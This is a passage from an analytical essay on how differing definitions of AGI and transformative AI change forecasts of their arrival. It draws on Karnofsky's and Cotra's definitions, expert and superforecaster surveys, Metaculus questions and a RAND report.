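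| Chollet's efficiency | No pass mark | They learn new puzzles in few actions, but only after far more training than any person gets |
| TED-AI | No | Epoch's employees still do better research work |

The verdict on Competent AGI is the least certain. Freelance projects involve a lot of drawing and animation, at which models are weaker than at writing or coding, so a fairer sample of cognitive tasks might take them past the halfway mark. Mollick, using a similar definition, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. It designed a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had produced it, but it also built a joyless website for a poetry course and didn't identify the problem until he complained.

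The Riemann proof would count for little under most of these definitions. Competent AGI requires breadth, which one subject can't supply, and a system has to be superb at almost everything to count as TED-AI. The proof wouldn't raise a ten-domain score either, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025.

The table also pools results from several models, which makes the case for AGI look stronger than it is for any one system. AGI Society raises this problem with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only formalized and verified it. Definitions of AGI usually refer to "a system", so a company with one model that excels at mathematics and another that excels at design would still need to combine them to meet those definitions.

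### Whose values, and is there anything to define?

Some critics think that better tests can't solve these problems. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is a *thick* concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means that it is worth having, so anyone who lists the tasks for AGI is also deciding what to value. OpenAI's charter favours paid work. *Levels of AGI* favours mental over physical work without explaining why, even though checking whether a robot has made coffee is no harder than grading an essay. Morris and colleagues do remark that robotics lags behind other AI, which explains why a physical requirement would delay AGI but doesn't show that manual skill matters less, so the criticism holds.

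*Unsocial Intelligence* accepts that definitions of AGI contain values, but argues that authors should acknowledge those values and that more people should have a say in them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that researchers should give up AGI as their overarching aim. It describes six "traps", including an *illusion of consensus*, when people use one word for different goals, and *generality debt*, when developers call a tool general to put off deciding what it is for. It recommends several specific goals instead, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities.

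Specific goals are especially useful when someone has to judge success. A hospital can check whether an AI finds tumours, but not whether it brings AGI closer. But Legg and Goertzel promoted the term "AGI" because they thought work on narrow problems had crowded out work on general ability. Morris and colleagues also note that people associate generality with capabilities that developers did not anticipate. A safety evaluator who checked only the abilities a developer had aimed for would miss those capabilities, so evaluators have a reason to measure generality even if researchers stop pursuing it.

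The philosopher Shannon Vallor raises a more basic objection, comparing general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things released. The concept "does not refer to anything real", Vallor writes in a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), and richer theories explain whatever it once explained. In a 2026 seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, Vallor urged scientists to help delegitimize its use. The psychologist Alison Gopnik agrees that general intelligence doesn't exist, and told Scientific American that mental abilities can conflict. For example, young children's minds change easily, which helps them learn quickly but makes them poor at long-term planning.

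People who do well on one kind of cognitive test also tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarize as the "*g* factor". This correlation doesn't prove that there is a single underlying cause, and it may not hold for machines. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories, a profile that would be extraordinary in a person.

The title of the 4gravitons post suggests a better reply, that AGI is an economic term. An employer who asks whether a machine can do most office jobs doesn't need to believe in a single quantity called intelligence. Similarly, officials can add up a decathlete's points without believing that one thing explains performance in all ten events. Vallor's objection need not rule out OpenAI's charter definition, HLMI or the levels of AGI, because they all refer to tasks.

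Claims about intelligence as a quantity are easier to challenge. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if all intelligences fit on one scale. If they don't, the *I* in the equation for an intelligence explosion has to stand for something more specific, such as research output or the number of tasks a system can do. A forecast for one of these may not hold for the others.

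## Transformative AI: defining a technology by its effects

Anyone who defines AGI has to choose which tasks a system must do, which people to compare it with and which tests to use. The term "transformative AI" avoids most of those choices because it is defined mainly by the technology's effects on the world.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. It judged causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply, so *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI by comparison with the largest changes in history. The term meant AI that "precipitates" a change at least roughly as important as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

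This definition doesn't require a general system, an agent or a single dominant machine. A program that could only read scientific papers and design experiments would count if it sped up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A dramatic advance in surveillance might also count. Karnofsky therefore expected the term to be less restrictive than "AGI" or "superintelligence". In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, said the organization wanted to discuss what could be very good or very bad about AI without first settling whether it could love or whether it would be one program or many.

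Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

- *Science*: it could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- *Work*: it could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
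- *Direct effects*: it is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. Under the detailed definition's condition about work, a system that could do most of the world's jobs at the price of human labor would qualify as soon as its developers finished it, but it would never meet the rough definition if nobody used it.

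### How large a change?

Most people who hear the rough definition imagine too small a change, according to Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. He suspects this is partly because of talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. To convey the intended size, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

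Other writers use the term for smaller changes. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone complained in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* that some people used it for changes like those electricity brought, while others meant a change as drastic as the Industrial Revolution. A later version of their paper, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), separates three levels, which they call "narrowly transformative", "transformative" and "radically transformative". The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* summarizes these as AI changing one economic sector, changing all sectors, and redefining how people measure human progress. AI as important as electricity would be transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme but not in Karnofsky's.

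Some economists use an even stricter definition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as software that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and concludes that this is a somewhat higher bar than AGI. It then quotes Karnofsky's definition as if it were equivalent, but Karnofsky chose his so that AI could be transformative without being AGI. An AI that revolutionized medicine and energy through scientific research but couldn't manage a shop would meet his definition but not the paper's.

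### Tenfold growth

In her 2020 report on AI timelines, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Growth would rise from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30. She chose the factor of ten by analogy with the Industrial Revolution, because world output grew by about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and about 1 per cent a year after 1850.

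An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 20 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (before 1700) | 693 | 1.02 |
| 1% (after 1850) | 70 | 1.2 |
| 3% (roughly today) | 23 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 38 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 190 |

Economists who study growth use similar thresholds. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* defines "explosive" growth as 20 per cent a year or more, which many growth models predict if machines can do every task. Others look at productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates that range from Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 extra percentage points a year to growth of more than 18 per cent a year in a model by Anton Korinek. These results conflict less than they seem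 to, because Acemoglu considers realistic adoption in the near term and Korinek models an economy that already has AGI.

A growth threshold is much easier to check than a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, but it sometimes gives odd results. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent a year for fifty years, the world economy would become 117 times larger, compared with 4.4 times at 3 per cent, but the AI would still fail Cotra's test. AI that caused human extinction would also fail, because the economy would stop growing. A government that used AI surveillance to make itself permanent might even slow growth. Karnofsky's rough definition could cover all three cases.

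### From effects back to capabilities

A growth rate doesn't tell engineers what to build or forecasters what to look for, so Cotra's report used a stand-in. AISafety.info describes it as a "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs. Cotra told Filan that a program that did remote work about as well, cheaply and quickly as a person would be enough to transform the economy, though it was probably a little more than necessary. Her forecast then took four steps:

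1. Estimate the computing power of the human brain. Her central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. Adjust for the fact that engineers' designs are usually less efficient than evolution's. She guessed that a transformative model built in 2020 would have to be ten times as large as the brain estimate.
3. Use trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model.
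4. Find the year in which somebody could afford that much computation.

The estimates of training computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. The target was also hypothetical, since a model counted as transformative if introducing it into the economy of 2020 would have doubled output within a couple of years. AI models arrive gradually, and if each takes over slightly more work than the last, together they could transform the economy without any one of them having so large an effect. Cotra accepted that a collection of specialized models might transform the economy before any single model did.

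In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky loosened the general definition to AI that brings "a new, qualitatively different future", and focused on a different stand-in, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It need not be AGI, because it could have an explosive effect without being able to do other jobs.

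In her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra lowered her threshold for transformative AI again. She had been picturing a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially research, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to create an AI scientist, first getting AI that makes AI research ten times faster would cut that to one year. The AI scientist could then speed up everything else.

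By this point the definition was again about what a system can do, and the effect on society had become a prediction, which may be wrong. In the equation for an intelligence explosion, automating research makes progress accelerate sharply only if the returns to research are high enough. Someone who doubts that the returns are that high could agree that AI will soon automate AI research and still deny that transformative AI is near.

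### When the effect comes late, or never

A definition based on effects can be applied with confidence only after the effects appear. Even then, it is unclear when transformative AI arrived. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* gives the example of AI in 2025 that would take ten years to cause a transition. The word "precipitates" in the definition doesn't settle whether transformative AI arrived in 2025 or 2035. A policymaker preparing for it would need the earlier date, even though an economist could confirm only the later one.

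Official statistics may lag too. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on the "productivity J-curve". When a broadly useful technology arrives, companies first spend heavily on retraining and reorganizing, and much of this investment doesn't appear in the accounts. Measured gains come later, so productivity figures can be weak even after a transition has begun.

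The effects also depend on law and politics. One reader of Cotra's update argued that AI would have to take over much of management to transform the economy, and that voters and officials were unlikely to let machines make decisions without human approval. Governments already restrict nuclear power and human cloning, and chip factories are expensive and easy to find. Another reader replied that people would probably not demand regulation until it was too late. If the first reader is right, forecasting transformative AI partly involves predicting legislation.

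This makes the forecast hard to judge afterwards. Suppose AI can do nearly every job by 2035, but governments phase it into workplaces over forty years to protect employment, and growth never exceeds 5 per cent. Because the policy prevented the event in the definition, someone who predicted transformative AI by 2040 would be judged wrong. Officials might then conclude that the warning had been exaggerated, even though it was the reason they acted. Such a policy need not be a mistake, since Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have shown that gradual adoption can be best for society when a technology's harms are uncertain.

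Cotra tries to remove this problem with the condition that people use the AI wherever it is profitable. The definition then depends on what would happen under full adoption, so a ban wouldn't change whether the AI counts as transformative. But nobody can observe growth in a hypothetical economy, so the definition loses the main advantage of a growth threshold, which is that anyone can check it.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

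The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem by dating three stages separately. *Capability existence* is when a system first has an ability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is when people have built that ability into widely used products or ways of working. *Societal transformation onset* is when the ability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between countries.

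Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation. In RAND's example, a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Cotra's report covers both stages, since her virtual professional is a capability and growth of 30 per cent a year is a transformation.

Which stage matters depends on the decision. Safety rules have to be based on capability, because a system that can help design a weapon is dangerous before most people can use it. Labour and education ministries can wait for more evidence from the economy. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

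The gaps between the stages may be long. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as people and institutions change, so a capability milestone is a poor guide to when society will feel the effects. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the factory around many small motors. Productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity.

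Sarma and colleagues reply that AI may spread faster. Companies can deliver software almost instantly through the cloud, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Highly capable AI might also help with its own adoption, for instance by redesigning a company's procedures, the step that took factory owners so long.

The figure for ChatGPT is weaker evidence than it seems because opening an account, like switching on an electric light, requires much less change than rebuilding a factory. The point about AI helping with its own adoption is stronger, but it depends on managers letting AI reorganize their firms and on regulators approving. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have good reason to warn against forecasting growth from capability milestones, at least for AI that still needs people to put it to use. Their argument applies much less to dangers that don't require wide adoption.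 A terrorist group needs only one copy of a model that can design a pathogen, and a company that automates its own AI research doesn't have to wait for anyone else to change.

### Too vague to forecast?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding has argued that "transformative AI" is too vague for anyone to forecast its arrival. The world economy almost tripled between about 1760 and 1840, the usual dates of the Industrial Revolution. It grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, while the Soviet Union collapsed and China became a superpower. Software was essential to much of that growth, so someone could claim that it has already brought about a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution.

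Vinding thinks Cotra's growth threshold is more precise but leaves out many of the futures people worry about. Even if growth fell to 1 per cent a year, AI could, over 150 years, change who holds power and lock in the values by which society runs. He thinks PASTA has a similar problem. Computers already do much of scientists' calculation and illustration, and the automated share of scientific work could rise from 90 to 99 per cent over many years without explosive growth.

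Karnofsky conceded that the term was "quite vague" and that he couldn't simply hand it to professional forecasters. But he thought it described something important, and he hadn't seen a better way to describe it. He added that Cotra's report allows for AI that is transformative without causing the economic growth she describes. Vinding answered that if the concept was unsuitable for scorable forecasts, it was strange to estimate the year transformative AI would arrive.

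Vinding is right that nobody could fairly score such a forecast. But a precise substitute, such as a forecast of when AI will replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, leaves a grantmaker needing a second forecast of how that date relates to the danger it wants to prevent. A vague estimate can also be good enough for a particular decision. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether there was a plausible case that the probability of transformative AI within ten to twenty years was in the tens of per cent. If every reasonable reading of the term gives a probability that high, the grantmaker can act without choosing between them, but it has to choose if some readings give 2 per cent and others 40.

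### What growth would highly capable AI bring?

Karger and colleagues avoid the term "transformative AI" by asking about capabilities and growth separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030, then predicted American economic growth at each level.

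In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and some robots can unload a dishwasher. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all of the programming jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and can work as a robot in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents were reminded that the scenarios describe capability, and that regulation or practical difficulties could delay adoption.

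Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth:

| Group | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

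Even annual growth of 5.3 per cent, the AI experts' forecast, would double the economy only every 13 years, far more slowly than Cotra's threshold requires. The machines in the rapid scenario would meet most definitions of AGI and Karnofsky's condition about work, yet the typical respondent in every group expected growth to fall well short of the threshold.

This doesn't directly refute Cotra, because respondents were predicting growth with realistic adoption, while her definition assumes that people use AI wherever it is profitable. Some AI experts also predicted growth well above 10 per cent a year, which the median doesn't show. The sample also has weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours, and just two of the economists in the final sample came from the group chosen for their prominence.

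Karger and colleagues found that for long-run outcomes, experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would come. The economist Tom Cunningham had instead suggested that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different capabilities. Given their finding, a more precise definition of AGI would leave most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes in place.

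### AI on a ten-level scale

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel uses a broader measure of AI's expected impact, the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch).

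The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at level 8, a 24 per cent chance of level 9 and an 11 per cent chance of level 10. Superforecasters gave 34, 23 and 8.5 per cent. Among experts who had also answered in summer 2025, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38 to 53 per cent.

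The scale has no exact boundaries, so two panellists could agree about the future and still choose different levels. But it shows how much the ambiguity Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noticed can matter. The experts' answers add up to a 70 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040 if "transformative" means at least as important as electricity, but 35 per cent if it means at least as important as agriculture.

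## How wording changes forecast dates

Researchers can measure how much wording matters by putting differently worded questions to random samples of the same experts. Grace and colleagues did this in October 2023, when they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. Of these, 2,778 took part. The results appeared in a journal two years later and are now a historical record, since the survey predates most of the systems in use in 2026.

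Each participant received a random selection of the questions, so the people who answered any one question were a random sample of all participants, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. If two groups gave very different answers, the cause is almost certainly a difference in the questions.

### Every task or every occupation

Two of the questions were about when machines would surpass people at everything. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply" than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any job, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and ignore work that inherently requires a human, such as jury duty.

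In the 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The table shows the year by which they gave each milestone a 50 per cent chance of being reached, along with the results of two earlier surveys with almost the same questions.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

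The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts looks incoherent. An accountant's job consists of tasks such as checking invoices, filing tax returns and calming anxious clients. Deciding what to do next and combining the results are tasks too. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, nothing is left for the accountant to do. So when HLMI arrives, FAOL should have arrived too, or very nearly.

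Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis of the answers, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows how large the inconsistency is. The researchers' combined forecast gives HLMI an 80 per cent chance by 2110, but FAOL only 50 per cent. Taken literally, these figures imply at least a 30 per cent chance that machines in 2110 would be able to do every task but not every job.

The HLMI question, unlike the FAOL question, also told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but this can't explain much of the gap. Researchers gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL slightly less than 20 per cent. Even if a disruption would make automation impossible, they would have needed to put the chance of one before 2047 at 60 per cent or more to account for the difference.

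A more promising explanation is that people asked about FAOL first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has read only the words "every task".

In the preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have thought FAOL required employers to actually adopt the machines. Respondents' answers about which jobs would be automated last count against the first explanation. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, so many AI researchers apparently expected jobs like their own to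 be automated last. The sciences followed with 77 answers and healthcare with 56.

Papers that give a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski checked twenty papers that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. To prevent such selective use, he recommends treating the HLMI and FAOL questions as two versions of one question and pooling the answers, which gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

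Pooling hides the conflict that makes both dates doubtful, although it stops authors from picking the date they prefer. Pooling also hides how divided the researchers were about FAOL. Many of their probabilities for 2080 and 2100 were close to zero and many others were close to 100 per cent, so an average describes few of them. Giving both dates takes only a few more words and shows readers the conflict.

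### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied how respondents gave their forecasts. They asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was within fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI), and the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. A person who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 25 years can express that view in either format.

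The question format mattered a great deal. People who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 50 per cent chance of HLMI after 34 years, compared with 17 years for people who gave years for fixed probabilities. All three surveys since 2016 found later dates when the years were fixed. The numbers in the question may act as hints, since someone asked to name the year when HLMI becomes 90 per cent likely may infer that it is bound to come. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

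The dates from the fixed-year and fixed-probability formats differ by 17 years, which is more than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 13-year shift is still informative because both surveys used the same mixture of formats. But comparing one survey's fixed-year answers with another's fixed-probability answers could suggest a large change of opinion when there had been none.

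In a third method, respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human ability since they began working in it. Projecting that progress forward gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance in the area, compared with 24 years to HLMI and 93 to FAOL.

Changing only the threshold can also shift the forecast date. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and published the results in 2019. The median respondent expected an even chance that AI could do 90 per cent of paid human tasks within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50. Unlike the HLMI and FAOL dates, these are consistent with each other, because the last few tasks may be the hardest. The forecast date for AGI therefore depends partly on whether it is defined as doing "most" or "virtually all" tasks.

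None of these surveys is a reliable guide to when things will happen. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Claude proved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute provides a more recent forecast. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked its panel of experts and superforecasters about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

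- *Performance*: in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by the standards of 2025, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- *Cost*: running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Panel members first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median was 80 per cent among both experts and superforecasters. Panel members then gave a date, assuming this would happen. The median expert said 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

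These dates are conditional, so 2050 is not the year by which experts gave AGI an even chance. If AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall probability by 2050 is 40 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability is 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, or about 2057. (The calculation is rough, since it combines medians from separate questions.)

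The superforecasters and the AI researchers both gave 2047, but for different milestones. The researchers' milestone, HLMI, includes physical tasks and has to be cheaper than human workers. The superforecasters' AGI needs to do only desk work and may cost five times as much as human workers. The researchers' date also takes account of people who answered "never", whereas the superforecasters' date assumes that AGI will arrive. The superforecasters therefore expected a much easier milestone no sooner than researchers surveyed three years earlier had expected a harder one.

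A footnote in the institute's post gives a different definition of AGI, a commercial system that surpasses "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that outperformed 95 per cent of the professionals in every office occupation at reasonable cost, but never matched the very best, would be AGI under the main definition but not under the footnote's. A system that surpassed the best people at twenty times their cost would meet only the footnote's definition. People who quote the 2050 date may be using either definition.

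The same panel expected narrower milestones much sooner. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was tasks of 3.4 hours at the same success rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts were probably too cautious about software, but that doesn't show how far off their forecasts are for a milestone that covers every office occupation.

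### Forecasting what a panel will say

To answer the panel's AGI question, members must partly predict each other's opinions, because AGI counts as having arrived only when most of them agree that it has. A similar question caused a dispute in 2025. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would later choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average prediction for rapid progress was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

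Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 per cent to choose it even if it doesn't. On average, she should expect a share of 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20 = 27 per cent, nearly three times the probability she gives to rapid progress. At least one panel member later admitted answering the simpler question of how likely each scenario was. The institute corrected its report, and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, now also says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of members to choose the rapid scenario.

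The researchers who run the panel asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. Nobody could then score a direct forecast, but anyone could count votes. The researchers also trust the whole panel's judgment more than any one member's. These are good reasons to ask about votes, but they don't justify reporting the answers as beliefs about AI. If the institute had asked for both the probability and the expected vote share, it would have had a forecast it could score and a clear record of what experts believed.

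The 2026 question about AGI avoids this confusion because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But the event still includes agreement, so a forecaster who expects a suitable system in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it qualifies, should answer 2045. Such an argument is likely, since informed people disagreed sharply about AGI in autumn 2026.

### Tests instead of judgment

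Forecasting platforms try to remove this dependence on opinion by specifying tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, posted the best-known question of this kind on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. A single system has to pass four tests:

- It reliably passes as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it and can send images and sound as well as text.
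- Connected to suitable robotic equipment, it assembles a complicated model car from instructions.
- It answers at least 75 per cent of the questions correctly in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90 per cent on average.
- It solves at least 90 per cent of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews.

Metaculus's four tests and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition each exclude some systems that the other would count as AGI. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would meet the institute's definition but fail on Metaculus. If a system passed all four tests but couldn't manage a legal case lasting several months, only Metaculus would count it as AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms have to choose narrow, checkable targets, and that this probably makes their dates earlier than those of surveys with broader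 definitions.

The median Metaculus forecast for this question was about 2070 in 2020, 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in early 2025. It rose to June 2033 by October 2025, then fell to September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. Because the forecasts all answer the same question, new evidence or new participants explain these shifts better than a change of definition does.

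Forecasts can give different dates even when they use the same criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that settles by the Metaculus criteria, has shown an expected year of 2036. Metaculus reports a median, but Manifold's figure is an average, which a small chance of a very late date can raise by several years.

Some of the earliest forecast dates are for milestones that involve only mental work. In November 2026 Shane Legg gave a provisional estimate of 65 per cent for "minimal AGI" arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. That forecast could be correct even if Legg's more demanding "full AGI" arrived years later.

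The AI Futures Project's TED-AI sets a higher standard, that of the top human experts. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who had made forecasts about AI in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI handles typical people's cognitive tasks | Before 2028 |
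| Respondents in the AI Futures Project's post | AI beats humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | One system passes four tests, including robotics | September 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in every office occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
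| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Harder milestones don't always get later forecast dates. The respondents in the AI Futures Project's post gave an early date under a demanding definition, so definitions explain only part of the variation in dates.

### A model's date depends on its target

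Definitions affect calculations as well as opinions. Cotra's 2020 model looked for the year in which somebody could afford to train a transformative system. Suppose a new target needs *m* times as much computation as the old one, and the amount that developers can afford grows by a factor of *g* each year. The new target then arrives later by

log *m* / log *g* years.

The same change of definition delays the forecast date less when progress is fast. If the new target needs a thousand times as much computation, the delay is about ten years when the affordable amount doubles every year, but only three years when it grows tenfold every year.

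It is therefore important to track what Cotra's model was meant to predict. She was forecasting transformative AI, and her model represented it with a program that could do most remote jobs. Grace and colleagues give the model's median as 2052, while Sarma and colleagues give a date of around 2050 but call the target "AGI". A developer could reach AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, which requires auditory skills and fast responses, before or after building such a program.

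By 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. She had lowered her target but also changed her mind about other things, so the shift doesn't measure the effect of the definition alone. Changing a model's inputs can matter as much as changing the definition. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind now give dates around 2030 when analysts use recent trends in computing and algorithms.

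### Definitions that change when people cite them

A later report can also attach a different definition to an existing forecast. The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues at first describes HLMI correctly, as machines that outperform people at every task. But a later chapter that compares the 2023 survey's dates for HLMI and FAOL describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey and sets a much lower standard.

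The mistake makes the 69-year gap look reasonable. If HLMI required only most professions and typical performance, it could easily arrive decades before machines could do every job better and more cheaply. The report's summary also makes the gap look reasonable by saying that FAOL requires economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to think about feasibility. The survey's wording rules out both explanations for the gap.

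Careful checking of references may not catch this kind of error. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and its authors then verified every citation. This citation is correct, since the survey does contain those dates. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the definition in the text with the question respondents answered.

The AI Futures Project's post changes the meaning of "HLMI" again, limiting it to cognitive tasks. One group expects HLMI by 2030 and another by 2047, but only the second had to consider whether robots could install wiring or perform surgery. A journalist who reported only the dates would make this look like a 17-year disagreement about one event.

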